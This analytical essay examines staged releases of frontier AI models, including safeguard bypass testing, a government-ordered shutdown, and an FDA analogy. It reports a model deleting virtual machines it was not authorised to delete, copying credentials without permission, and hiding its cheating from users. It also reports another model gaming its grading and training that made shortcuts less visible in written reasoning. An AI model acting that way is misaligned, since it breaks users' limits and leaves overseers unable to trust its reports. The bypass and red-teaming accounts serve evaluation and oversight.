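However, the evidence may not apply to the stronger model. Attackers have little reason to spend weeks on the safeguards of a model that is only slightly better than the alternatives, but much more reason to do so for a model like Mythos. OpenAI had a similar problem in 2019, when months without visible misuse of the smaller GPT-2 models provided little evidence about the largest. The safeguards also differ between the two models, because they include a probe that Anthropic has to train separately for each one.

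### What Anthropic learned from the trial

Anthropic did not say in April how many attempts it wanted to observe or what error rate would be low enough. It released Fable 5 less than eight weeks later. It does not appear to have published a separate account of the trial's results, but some of its later publications contain relevant evidence.

The system card for Fable 5 compares how well different models' safeguards withstood an automated attacker. Anthropic built the attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual training to refuse, and had it try to make models complete short offensive tasks. The attacker could send up to 400 messages per attempt, and start again from an earlier point when a safeguard blocked it. It succeeded at 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7, 57% against its successor Opus 4.8, and 5% against Fable 5.

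The safeguards that Anthropic tested on the public in April usually failed against a persistent attacker, but the June version was far better. It is unclear how much the public trial contributed to the improvement. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem. In a later description of how it trains its cybersecurity classifiers, it mentioned a set of harmful exchanges that it had extended with attacks from its own automated red-teamers. Internal work like this could explain most of the improvement.

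The clearest published use of data from the trial concerns wrongly blocked requests. For the system card of Fable 5.1, a successor released on 1 September, Anthropic sampled real cybersecurity traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. Anthropic then measured how often each model's safeguards would block them. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5. Real traffic is useful here because researchers who invent harmless requests may not think of the ones that confuse a classifier. But Anthropic published this result almost three months after the release of Fable 5, so we can't use it to judge whether the trial gave good grounds for that release.

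Open access to Anthropic's weaker models also attracted real attackers, whom no vetted cohort would have included. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. In others, suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters stole data for extortion. Anthropic says it used each case to strengthen its safeguards.

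The summary of the cases identifies the models involved only by family (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). It doesn't give the number of attacks that Opus 4.7's new safeguards stopped or the number that got through, and a safety case would need both.

### How Fable 5's safeguards work

Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, the Glasswing partners' version, but has misuse classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competitor). When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the app tells the user. Through the API, developers get a refusal with a reason by default, but can choose to have another model answer.

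A weaker answer is less annoying than no answer, so Anthropic could make the classifiers strict. It deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, and calls them a safety margin. Someone who gets slightly past the classifier should reach only material within the margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the margin was much larger than for any earlier model. At launch, an Anthropic manager told Axios that the company expected fewer needless fallbacks as testing continued after release (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*).

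According to Anthropic's launch announcement, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure measures how often the safeguards affect users, but it gives almost no information about misuse. Suppose a million users have one session each, and 4% of the sessions, or 40,000, trigger a fallback. If one user in 100,000 is a serious attacker, as in the earlier example, only about ten sessions come from attackers. Nearly all the fallbacks would affect people with no bad intentions, and the average would look the same whether the classifiers caught all ten attackers or none.

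For biology, Anthropic restricted the topic instead of the users. It blocked almost all biology requests at launch because it was no longer sure that blocking a narrow set was enough. Two months later, it reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing, while still blocking professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) argues that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. The company attributes the improvement to more detailed classifier rules, expert comments, and retraining. It could have done most of that without any public use, so the restricted stage mainly gave Anthropic time to improve the biology safeguards while people could use the model for everything else.

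Public release did lead to one very quick correction. The original safeguard on AI development could weaken the model's help without notifying the user. Users objected strongly, and by 11 June Anthropic had replaced it with a visible fallback to an Opus model. Their complaint was about honesty towards customers, which few red-teamers would have been checking.

### Tests before release

In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that an outside bug bounty had produced no universal bypass in over 1,000 hours of testing. The system card shows that those hours went into attacks on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, while a smaller, private contest targeted Fable 5 itself. Several organisations also ran their own tests:

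| Testers | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two bypasses, each for one of the simpler tasks |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No bypass |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | A bypass for single questions, which sometimes worked for several steps of a longer task |
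| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier method, and about five days looking for a universal bypass | A bypass for one browser exploit and several for simpler tasks, but none universal |
| 10a Labs | The same classifiers | About 20 hours on one ransomware task | No bypass |

These were determined attempts, which the attack calculation for self-driving cars showed to be more informative than a large number of peaceful users. The rule of three would put the success rate below about 0.15% if the 2,000 private submissions had been independent and typical of real attacks, but they were neither. Anthropic points out that participants couldn't automate their attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. The contest was also short, and identity checks limited who could take part.

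The UK institute's result is the most worrying. Its testers needed only a few hours to get answers to single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They couldn't yet get the model to complete long attacks reliably, but they were still trying when Anthropic released it. The institute called the results interim and warned against using the time spent to measure the strength of the safeguards, because it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test.

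Another partner found that Fable 5 did not comply with any harmful single-turn requests, even with 30 publicly known bypass techniques. The two results are compatible because the safeguards seem to have worked very well against people who copy known techniques and much less well against experts who develop new ones.

Anthropic released the model anyway because it did not claim that the safeguards were unbreakable. It expected them to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. It also wanted any remaining universal bypass to take so much time and resources that Anthropic could detect and stop an attack before anyone used the bypass at scale. A safety case built on this claim depends as much on monitoring after release as on testing before it. Anthropic said it would quickly update its defences if someone published a universal bypass, but it didn't name any finding that would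 make it withdraw the model.

### Why Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days

To support this monitoring, Anthropic began keeping all traffic for 30 days on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability. A classifier that checks one exchange at a time can miss attacks spread over many requests that each look harmless. Stored traffic also helps the company investigate wrongly blocked requests.

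When someone reports a new bypass, Anthropic can also search the past 30 days for other people who used it. This increases the chance of noticing a failure, which mattered a lot in the attack calculation. Because the search goes back only 30 days, Anthropic could miss an attacker who used a bypass once and then kept quiet for longer.

The policy removes a privacy protection that some business customers had. Their contracts said Anthropic would keep none of their data, but Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that those terms no longer apply to traffic on these models and that customers can't opt out. Anthropic says it logs all human access to the data, doesn't train new models on it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases.

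### Nineteen days offline

On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred foreign nationals anywhere, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for businesses from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls on AI. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

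The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get Fable 5 to identify security flaws in software despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit one. CNAS adds that researchers at several other companies reportedly found bypasses too, and that the government acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access.

Anthropic complied but objected publicly in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It wrote that the letter gave no details of the concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". It also said it supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

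On 26 June, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

The version with fewer safeguards came back first because Anthropic knew who would use it. A developer that has vetted its users can obey an order that covers only some of them, but Anthropic didn't know the nationality of the public model's hundreds of millions of users, so it had to cut off everyone. The company did at least show that it could withdraw a public model the same day, which a safety case for a cautious release should establish.

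### Did the public find what the testers had missed?

The events of June seem to support a simple argument for broad release. Experts attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours, and then outsiders got around them within three days. By this argument, a limited deployment would have given Anthropic false confidence.

But the outsiders who found the problem were Amazon researchers, not members of the general public. Amazon was already a Glasswing partner, and its researchers had the skills that Anthropic looked for in partners, but Glasswing had given them no safeguards to bypass. If Anthropic had given the partners an early copy of Fable 5 and asked them to attack it, Amazon might well have found the same problem before the release. Some customers had early access to Fable 5, but the customer comments that Anthropic published were about how useful the model was. This evidence suggests that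 the earlier small groups missed the problem because of what Anthropic gave them and asked them to do, and that a small group with the right task could have found it.

The testers had found a similar weakness by launch day, though not Amazon's particular technique. The UK institute's bypass, which Anthropic described in the system card that day, also produced answers about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Judging by the published descriptions, it was at least as broad as Amazon's.

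Anthropic says the finding was minor. It reports that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. In its view, Amazon had got only into the safety margin. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the incident and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, which had issued the directive.

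This evidence is fairly strong, but nearly all of it comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the answer. CNAS wrote on 26 June, before Anthropic published its comparisons, that the severity was still in dispute. Anthropic's account also changed. On 12 June, it said the technique identified a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and it did not mention the exploit demonstration until its account of 30 June.

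The comparison with other models is also limited, because finding the same flaws with weaker models shows only that this particular output was harmless. To find out how dangerous the bypass was, someone would have to use it on flaws that only a model like Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to such models, but it has not published a test of that kind.

The finding was probably minor. If so, the June events don't show that small groups of testers are inadequate. The safeguards behaved roughly as Anthropic had predicted, and people found narrow bypasses but no universal one. If the finding was serious, it shows that a cohort must receive the public version of the safeguards, attack it for longer, and include people from outside the usual testing firms. Either way, three days of public access provided little evidence about criminals, who would not have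 reported what they found.

The classification matters because a single failure can change the conclusion a great deal, as in the attack calculation. This gives the developer a strong incentive to call a finding borderline after the fact, so the developer needs to define what counts as a failure before testing begins.

### What changed in the safeguards

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts more harmless coding and debugging. This trade-off is common after an incident. Developers can easily show that a safeguard stops one known technique, but it also disrupts thousands of legitimate users, and its effect on unknown techniques remains uncertain.

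Anthropic later relaxed its safeguards. Since 1 September, Fable 5.1 has let anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code. It still blocks searching compiled programs, because defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. It also still blocks writing exploits, which is more dangerous than finding vulnerabilities. Less than three months after the shutdown, Anthropic was openly offering much of what Amazon had needed a bypass to get.

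The company also opened a channel on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit bypasses, and set up a team to monitor reports around the clock. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, it began to draft a scale for how serious a bypass is. Anthropic proposes five levels, from informational to critical, based on four questions:

- How far does the bypass take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
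- For how many different kinds of attack does it work?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily can others discover it?

If the answer to the first question is "not at all", the scoring stops and the finding counts as informational. Amazon's finding would probably get this rating if Anthropic's comparisons are right. Comparing a finding with existing tools makes sense when judging how urgent a single incident is. But the baseline rises as other companies release more capable models, so a bypass that would have been critical one year could count as harmless the next, even though attackers as a whole have become more dangerous.

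CNAS proposes a similar list, with the useful addition of whether a bypass works for one question, a conversation or a long autonomous task. That distinction fits the UK institute's results well, since its testers had found a bypass for single questions but had made only partial progress on one for long autonomous tasks. CNAS would also have CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each bypass and judge its severity, so the rating would depend less on the developer.

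### Misuse after the return

Only one of the misuse cases in Anthropic's September report, a case of distillation, involved Fable 5 or a Mythos-class model. That is encouraging but weak evidence. Fable 5 was available for only a little over two of the nine months the report covers. Anthropic chose the most notable cases instead of publishing a full count, and it could include only misuse it had detected. Attackers also had an easier option in Anthropic's weaker models, which were still useful to them and had weaker safeguards.

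Independent testing adds some support. In July, the research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports no universal bypass of Fable 5 for less than an estimated $14,000, and a more than hundredfold difference in cost between the strongest and weakest of the four models. These estimates are useful because a safety case can compare them with attackers' budgets. But the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues considers novices with budgets of up to $30,000, so a minimum of $14,000 does not rule out all of them.

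In September, Anthropic wrote that it had still found no evidence of a critical bypass for Fable 5. It hadn't reported one before the June shutdown either, so the September statement is informative mainly because the model had since spent two months in ordinary use and under attack by bounty hunters and outside researchers.

### The threat of recall and the reporting of failures

Limited deployment produces evidence only if people look for failures and report them. If a government may withdraw a model because of one narrow bypass, each report becomes a risk to the developer. The developer could respond by running fewer bounties, keeping testers' contracts strict, or rating awkward findings as minor. Companies that depend on the model may also hesitate to report problems.

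Whether a developer is better off reporting a bypass depends partly on how often reports lead to recalls. Suppose that an unreported bypass has a one in five chance of coming out anyway, and that the government would then recall the model and punish the developer for hiding it. If every report also led to a recall, the developer would lose less by reporting only if the punishment did it more than four times as much harm as the recall. If only one report in ten led to a recall, it would lose less by reporting even with no extra punishment. A government that wants to hear about failures should therefore keep its response to minor ones mild. Public bounties also encourage reporting, because they make a hidden bypass more likely to come out.

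Anthropic did not become noticeably more secretive after June. It promised to tell the government quickly about significant bypasses and to share new safeguards for independent testing. On 30 July, it disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were running without cybersecurity safeguards for an evaluation and that an outside company's test environment had mistakenly given them internet access. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits the company's August report on its models' risks with revealing alarming information that Anthropic had no obligation to publish.

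These disclosures are a good sign, but they mostly concern what models did in tests. Admitting that users can bypass the safeguards of a publicly available model is more likely to provoke another recall than disclosing test results. Anthropic also decides for itself which bypasses are significant enough to report, and it made its promises while working to restore and widen access to its models. Its behaviour may not predict what a less open company would do.

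An agreed scale would reduce the conflict if each level came with a known response. CNAS lists several steps short of a shutdown, such as fixing the bypass, strengthening the safeguards as a whole, or restricting access to users who have proved their identity. The last option would let a government move a public model back into limited deployment while the developer repairs it. Anthropic could not restrict access this way in June because it had no way to sort its users quickly enough. A developer that wants this option has to build identity checks before release.

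## GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon: two short previews

On 26 June 2026, two weeks after Anthropic took Fable 5 offline, OpenAI released its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers. The US government had asked for this limited deployment, which ended with a public release on 9 July. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to trusted cyber defenders on 30 September and to the public on 13 October. Both restricted stages lasted 13 days, and each company promised on the first day that wider release would come soon.

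### The June executive order

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on AI models with advanced cyber abilities, which it calls covered frontier models. The order gave officials until 1 August to design a voluntary review, according to *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. A developer could ask whether its model qualified, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days of government access, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft, adds that agencies would use classified tests to set the threshold for a covered model, and that the order does not authorise mandatory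 licensing.

Both law firms place the 30-day period before release to the trusted partners, though news reports often describe it as coming before public release. In the law firms' sequence, the government tests a model first, then the partners use it, and then the public gets it. With GPT-5.6, officials had seen the model's abilities in advance but were still testing it while the partners used it.

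### Why OpenAI restricted the release

The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to release Sol first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's own results support the comparison, since Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of turning known browser flaws into exploits, while producing about a third as much text.

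OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) cites the government's request, but also argues that tests cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and that this uncertainty, together with the jump in ability, justified stronger safeguards and a phased release. This argument from real use may be correct, but it probably does not explain the decision. OpenAI had not planned to restrict the model until the White House asked, according to a Politico report cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request*.

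OpenAI also objected to making the arrangement permanent. It argued that government-controlled access keeps the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It accepted the restriction as the quickest route to general release while helping the government develop a repeatable process for companies to follow.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a White House official denied that the government had approved anything and said decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". That is formally correct, but the shutdown of Fable 5 had just shown OpenAI what the government could do to a company's product. The voluntary framework also did not exist yet. WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that OpenAI's executives told reporters they had sent the government a list of customers and received feedback on it, but could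 not share how the White House made its choices.

Without a framework, the model had no agreed standard to meet. OpenAI's announcement gave a timetable ("the coming weeks") but no criterion for ending the preview. Before the preview began, chief executive Sam Altman told staff he hoped to release the model a couple of weeks later, and the company did so almost to the day. OpenAI's objection seems stronger against a permanent version of this process, with no published standard, than against a single 13-day delay. In September, the company also put GPT-6 Astra through a voluntary government review, which Altman called a "productive process" (Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026)).

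### What the customers could test

OpenAI had not named any of the roughly 20 customers when the preview began, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). The customers used the model through the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. By 8 July, OpenAI was expanding the preview to other countries (Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*).

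Unlike the Project Glasswing partners, these customers encountered safeguards that blocked requests. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model decides whether to block the answer. For Sol, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's internal activity as it writes. If they detect a likely violation, the answer pauses for another check.

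OpenAI expected these checks to interrupt some legitimate work and wrote that this was "part of what the preview is designed to test." It wanted to learn whether customers could still do their normal work, and to reduce unnecessary blocks before general release.

A small group of honest customers can answer this question in two weeks. Suppose they send 100,000 requests a day and the safeguards wrongly block one in 500. After 13 days, OpenAI would have about 2,600 wrongly blocked requests, enough to estimate the rate to within about 4% if the blocks are independent. The same 1.3 million requests would probably include no serious attacks. The estimate would also apply only to similar customers using the standard safeguards. Approved organisations could also get versions with relaxed safeguards, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

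### What changed in 13 days

Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with the government (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). He said officials raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them (Quartz, 2026). CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, did the testing, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions.

Outsiders can look for the changes by comparing OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), from the first day of the preview, with its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from the day of general release.

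| | 26 June | 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's conclusion about the safeguards | Sufficient for the preview period | Sufficient for general release |
| Share of harmful cyber cases that the monitoring system caught in a deliberately hard test | 81.6% | 80.6% |
| What OpenAI's cyber policy assumes about current models | Better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks | Better at finding and fixing flaws than at reliably completing autonomous attacks on hardened targets |
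| Outside attempts to bypass the safeguards | Expert testing mentioned, without separate results | Accounts of testing by four private organisations and the UK AI Security Institute |

The first row is a real example of the smaller safety case. In June, OpenAI claimed only that its safeguards were good enough for a few known customers, and in July it extended the claim to everyone. The wider claim needed more evidence, which came mainly from professional testers. OpenAI credits none of it to the preview customers in its summary of the main findings or its account of the safeguards.

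The four private organisations had begun testing on 3 June, more than three weeks before the preview. OpenAI let them read the monitor's reasoning and see immediately how the classifiers labelled each attempt, which real attackers could not do. OpenAI fixed everything they found before general release. The organisations did not need customers for this work, although the delay gave them more time for it.

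OpenAI also said that it was now taking a "more conservative approach" and that Sol's safeguards blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those of earlier models. Users could retry blocked requests on a weaker model. OpenAI did not say how much of the increase came after 26 June, or how much of the blocked activity was legitimate. Customers annoyed by the safeguards would have pushed OpenAI to relax them, so the stricter policy probably came from the testers or the officials.

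### The bypasses that the UK institute found

The UK institute tested the safeguards in several rounds, and OpenAI fixed the problems the institute found after each round. In every round, the institute found universal bypasses, each of which worked across many cybersecurity tasks. Some let the model carry out long autonomous work, such as finding flaws and developing exploits. The testers often needed only hours to find a bypass, and the bypasses did not seem to make the model less capable.

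OpenAI's safety argument depends heavily on preventing bypasses of this kind. OpenAI reasons that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of steps, so the effort required will rise rapidly if an attacker needs a new bypass for each step. An attacker with a universal bypass can reuse it instead.

OpenAI does not give the number of rounds. Suppose there were three. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of another success after s successes in n attempts as (s + 1)/(n + 2), if we start with no idea how likely success is. After three successes in three rounds, the estimated chance that a fourth would succeed is 4/5. OpenAI's repairs should lower that chance, but the institute expected further testing to find similar bypasses.

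OpenAI therefore cannot have required a testing round that found no universal bypass, but it had other grounds for releasing the model. The institute's testers knew the exact wording of the safeguards' rules and, like the private testers, could see how the safeguards classified each attempt, so a real attacker would probably need longer to find a bypass. OpenAI also reviews suspicious accounts, which may catch someone who makes many attempts.

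OpenAI also argued that Sol had limited abilities. The company's Preparedness Framework, which governs how it handles dangerous capabilities, has a "Critical" level for models that can, for example, write working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. Sol spent days attacking well-defended software, including browsers, and found promising flaws but never produced a full exploit.

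The UK institute also tested Sol on a less well-defended target, a simulated company network that took 32 steps to attack. Sol succeeded in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. The institute judged that Sol could attack at least small, poorly defended company networks if someone gave it a way in and told it to attack. These results fit the narrower assumption in OpenAI's July policy, although the policy's summary kept the broader wording. The case for general release was therefore much stronger for browsers and other hardened software than for the many small organisations with weak security.

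### Evidence that did not need a preview

OpenAI also studied ordinary use by taking past conversations between ChatGPT users and GPT-5.5, removing the last answer from each, and having Sol write a new one. An automated grader counted the new answers that broke OpenAI's rules. From these counts, OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of Sol's turns would violate its harassment policy, and that violations overall would be about as common as with GPT-5.5.

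To check the method, OpenAI used it to simulate GPT-5.5 and compared the results with GPT-5.5's actual behaviour. The simulated rates were typically off by a factor of about 1.2 for rule-breaking content and 1.5 for the model's own misbehaviour, such as misreporting its work.

For fairly common problems, this test provides better evidence than a preview with 20 customers, because the requests come from a broad sample of the people who will use the model. It also does no harm, since nobody receives the answers. But it can't show what people will do with new abilities, or how attackers will adapt to new safeguards. A preview is worth the delay only if it provides evidence on questions like these.

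OpenAI's staff had also been using Sol. In one case, an employee authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, shut down what was running on them, and may have destroyed unsaved work. In another case, it copied login credentials between machines without permission so that a job would keep running. Sol rarely did things that users would strongly object to, but it did them more often than GPT-5.5. On the first day of the preview, OpenAI had reported the model's general tendency to exceed users' intentions.

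Customers might have found more cases like these, but they would probably miss some. The UK institute gave Sol machine-learning tasks with impossibly high target scores to see whether it would cheat. Sol often left its cheating out of its messages to the user, or played it down, even though it called the same methods cheating in its private reasoning. A monitor that reads the reasoning is much more likely to notice this than a customer who sees only the final message. As in the attack calculation for self-driving cars, a lack of complaints is weak evidence if observers would miss most failures.

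### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Argon as "rolling out soon" in *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). Thirteen days later, a second post, also titled *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Google said feedback from early users would help it refine the safeguards. But the trusted defenders received the model without its cyber safeguards, so they could not report directly on how well those worked.

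| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| First users | About 20 customers approved by the US government | Trusted cyber defenders |
| Length of the restricted stage | 13 days | 13 days |
| Cyber safeguards during that stage | On, with relaxed versions for some | Off for the trusted defenders |
| Stated purpose | Continue testing, and find out how much the safeguards obstruct normal work | Use feedback to refine the safeguards |
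| Timing promised for wider release | "In the coming weeks" | "Soon" |

Like the Glasswing partners, the defenders could still provide evidence about the model's practical abilities, its own refusals and any misbehaviour. Their requests could also provide indirect evidence about the safeguards. If its agreements with the defenders allow it, Google could run their recorded requests through the public version's classifiers and count how many they would block, as Anthropic did with defensive traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

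Replaying requests can't show how users would respond to a real block, though. They might reword the request, try another tool or give up, and the rest of the recorded conversation would never take place. Blocks also add up over long tasks. If a classifier wrongly blocks one request in 500 and a task takes 50 requests, about 9.5% of tasks would hit at least one block, assuming blocks are independent. The replay could estimate that percentage, but not how many of the interrupted tasks users would still finish.

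The defenders could have shown Google how well the public safeguards resist attack only if Google had also given them the version with those safeguards and asked them to attack it. Anthropic could have done the same with its Glasswing partners.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which Google published on the day of general release, includes evidence from the company's own training and testing. Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, but in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Both findings are useful to a safety case that rests on the model's good behaviour, and neither required outside users.

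Google also described a training run that penalised a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cited this as a reason not to penalise a model's written reasoning. Outside users could hardly have discovered the problem, because finding it required knowledge of the training and access to the reasoning. Seeing only the model's answers, they might even have thought the model had improved.

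Thirteen days is a short time to turn feedback into better safeguards, but a company could make a narrow repair in that time if someone reported a specific failure early enough. In June, Anthropic took less than three weeks to train and deploy a classifier against the technique that Amazon had reported. Google would have found it much harder to finish a broad revision during its preview, because it would have needed to test the safeguards again on both attacks and legitimate requests.

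### Reasons for publishing little

A developer might have innocent reasons to publish little about what its first users found. Describing a bypass in detail could help attackers. OpenAI says it left such details out of its public account of the safeguards, which summarises a longer internal report. Customers may not want competitors to know how they use a new model. Staff had only 13 days and may have been too busy fixing problems to write about them.

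The government was less free to publish. The executive order calls for classified tests, and in June the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. This makes it hard for outsiders to check how important Altman's "many changes" were.

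None of these reasons prevents a developer from publishing totals. OpenAI could report how many requests the preview customers sent, what share the safeguards blocked, how many of those blocks were mistakes, and which changes followed, without naming a customer or describing a bypass. Soon after the preview ends, a developer can also no longer cite a lack of time. Drug regulators can make follow-up studies a binding condition of early approval, but in its announcement OpenAI committed only to a fuller set of test results, not to reporting what the preview had shown.

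The GPT-5.6 preview was more than a formality, although a critic could call both previews formalities because each company had promised wider release before it had any results. OpenAI closed known bypasses before the public got the model, and it says it also made changes in response to officials. According to Fortune (2026), the government wanted to keep such abilities from criminals and hostile states. A 13-day delay alone does little to achieve that, but it helps more if testers use the time to strengthen the safeguards, as they did here. The delay probably made the release somewhat safer, even if the White House imposed it partly for political reasons.

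The testers could have done the same work without any customers, so GPT-5.6's preview looks more like a useful delay than a successful limited deployment. Argon's preview was even less suited to completing a safety case for the public version, because it left out the cyber safeguards that general release would depend on. More time would not have solved this. The UK institute's testers learned more about Sol's safeguards from a few hours of attacks than they probably would have from a year of ordinary work by approved customers.

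## Drugs approved on early evidence: making the later study happen

Neither of the 13-day previews had a published exit criterion, and neither company had to report what its first users found. Drug regulators also allow some products to be used before the evidence is complete, but since 1992 US rules have required the manufacturer to run a further study. Many of these studies were late, and Congress tightened the rules in 2022.

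### How trials widen exposure

A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials. Phase 1 tests it in a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find a tolerable dose. Phase 2 tests it in up to a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment, in about 630 patients on average according to *From Signal to Certainty*, an article on drugs for lung disease. The company goes on to the next phase only if the last one went well enough, and it writes down what each trial will measure before the trial starts.

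Even a phase 3 trial is small compared with the number of patients who may later take the drug. If none of 630 patients has a particular side effect, the rule of three excludes only rates above about 1 in 210. At that rate, nearly 500 of the next 100,000 patients would have it.

Trial volunteers also tend to be healthier than later patients. Cancer trials often exclude people who struggle with daily activities, have abnormal blood tests or recently took another drug. RAPS's *FDA finalizes three guidances to broaden cancer clinical trial eligibility* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has finalised guidance on all three kinds of criteria to broaden participation. The bias is harder to fix when an AI system is released only to vetted users, because attackers won't sign up to be studied, whereas sicker patients will usually join a trial that admits them.

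### Accelerated approval, step by step

The FDA created accelerated approval during the AIDS crisis, when patients were dying while new treatments went through long trials. It covers serious conditions with few good treatments. The company first shows that its drug improves a surrogate endpoint, an indirect measure such as tumour size that the FDA considers reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. Doctors can then prescribe the drug while the company runs a confirmatory trial to test whether patients live longer, feel better or function better. The FDA converts the approval to a regular one if the trial confirms a benefit, and can withdraw the approval if it doesn't.

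*Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) distinguishes these measures from validated surrogates such as LDL cholesterol. A surrogate is validated when a body of evidence, beyond correlation alone, shows that treatments that change it also change the outcome. By this standard, most safety tests of AI models are unvalidated surrogates. The time red-teamers need to find a bypass plausibly predicts how often criminals will succeed, but nobody has shown that doubling that time halves misuse.

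Surrogates also tend to measure benefit and miss harm. The FDA approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because it seemed to delay tumour growth. Four later trials failed to confirm a benefit, partly because more patients died from the treatment, and the FDA withdrew its approval for this use in 2011.

The slowest case was Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. The FDA approved it in 2011 after a trial of 463 women, according to RAPS's *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*. The company finished the confirmatory trial in 2019, 64 months late, BioPharma Dive reports. The trial did not confirm a benefit. FDA staff proposed withdrawal in 2020, and the company asked for a hearing, which took place two years later. The FDA withdrew the drug 30 months after the proposal, and women could receive it for about four years after the confirmatory trial ended.

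### How often the later evidence arrived

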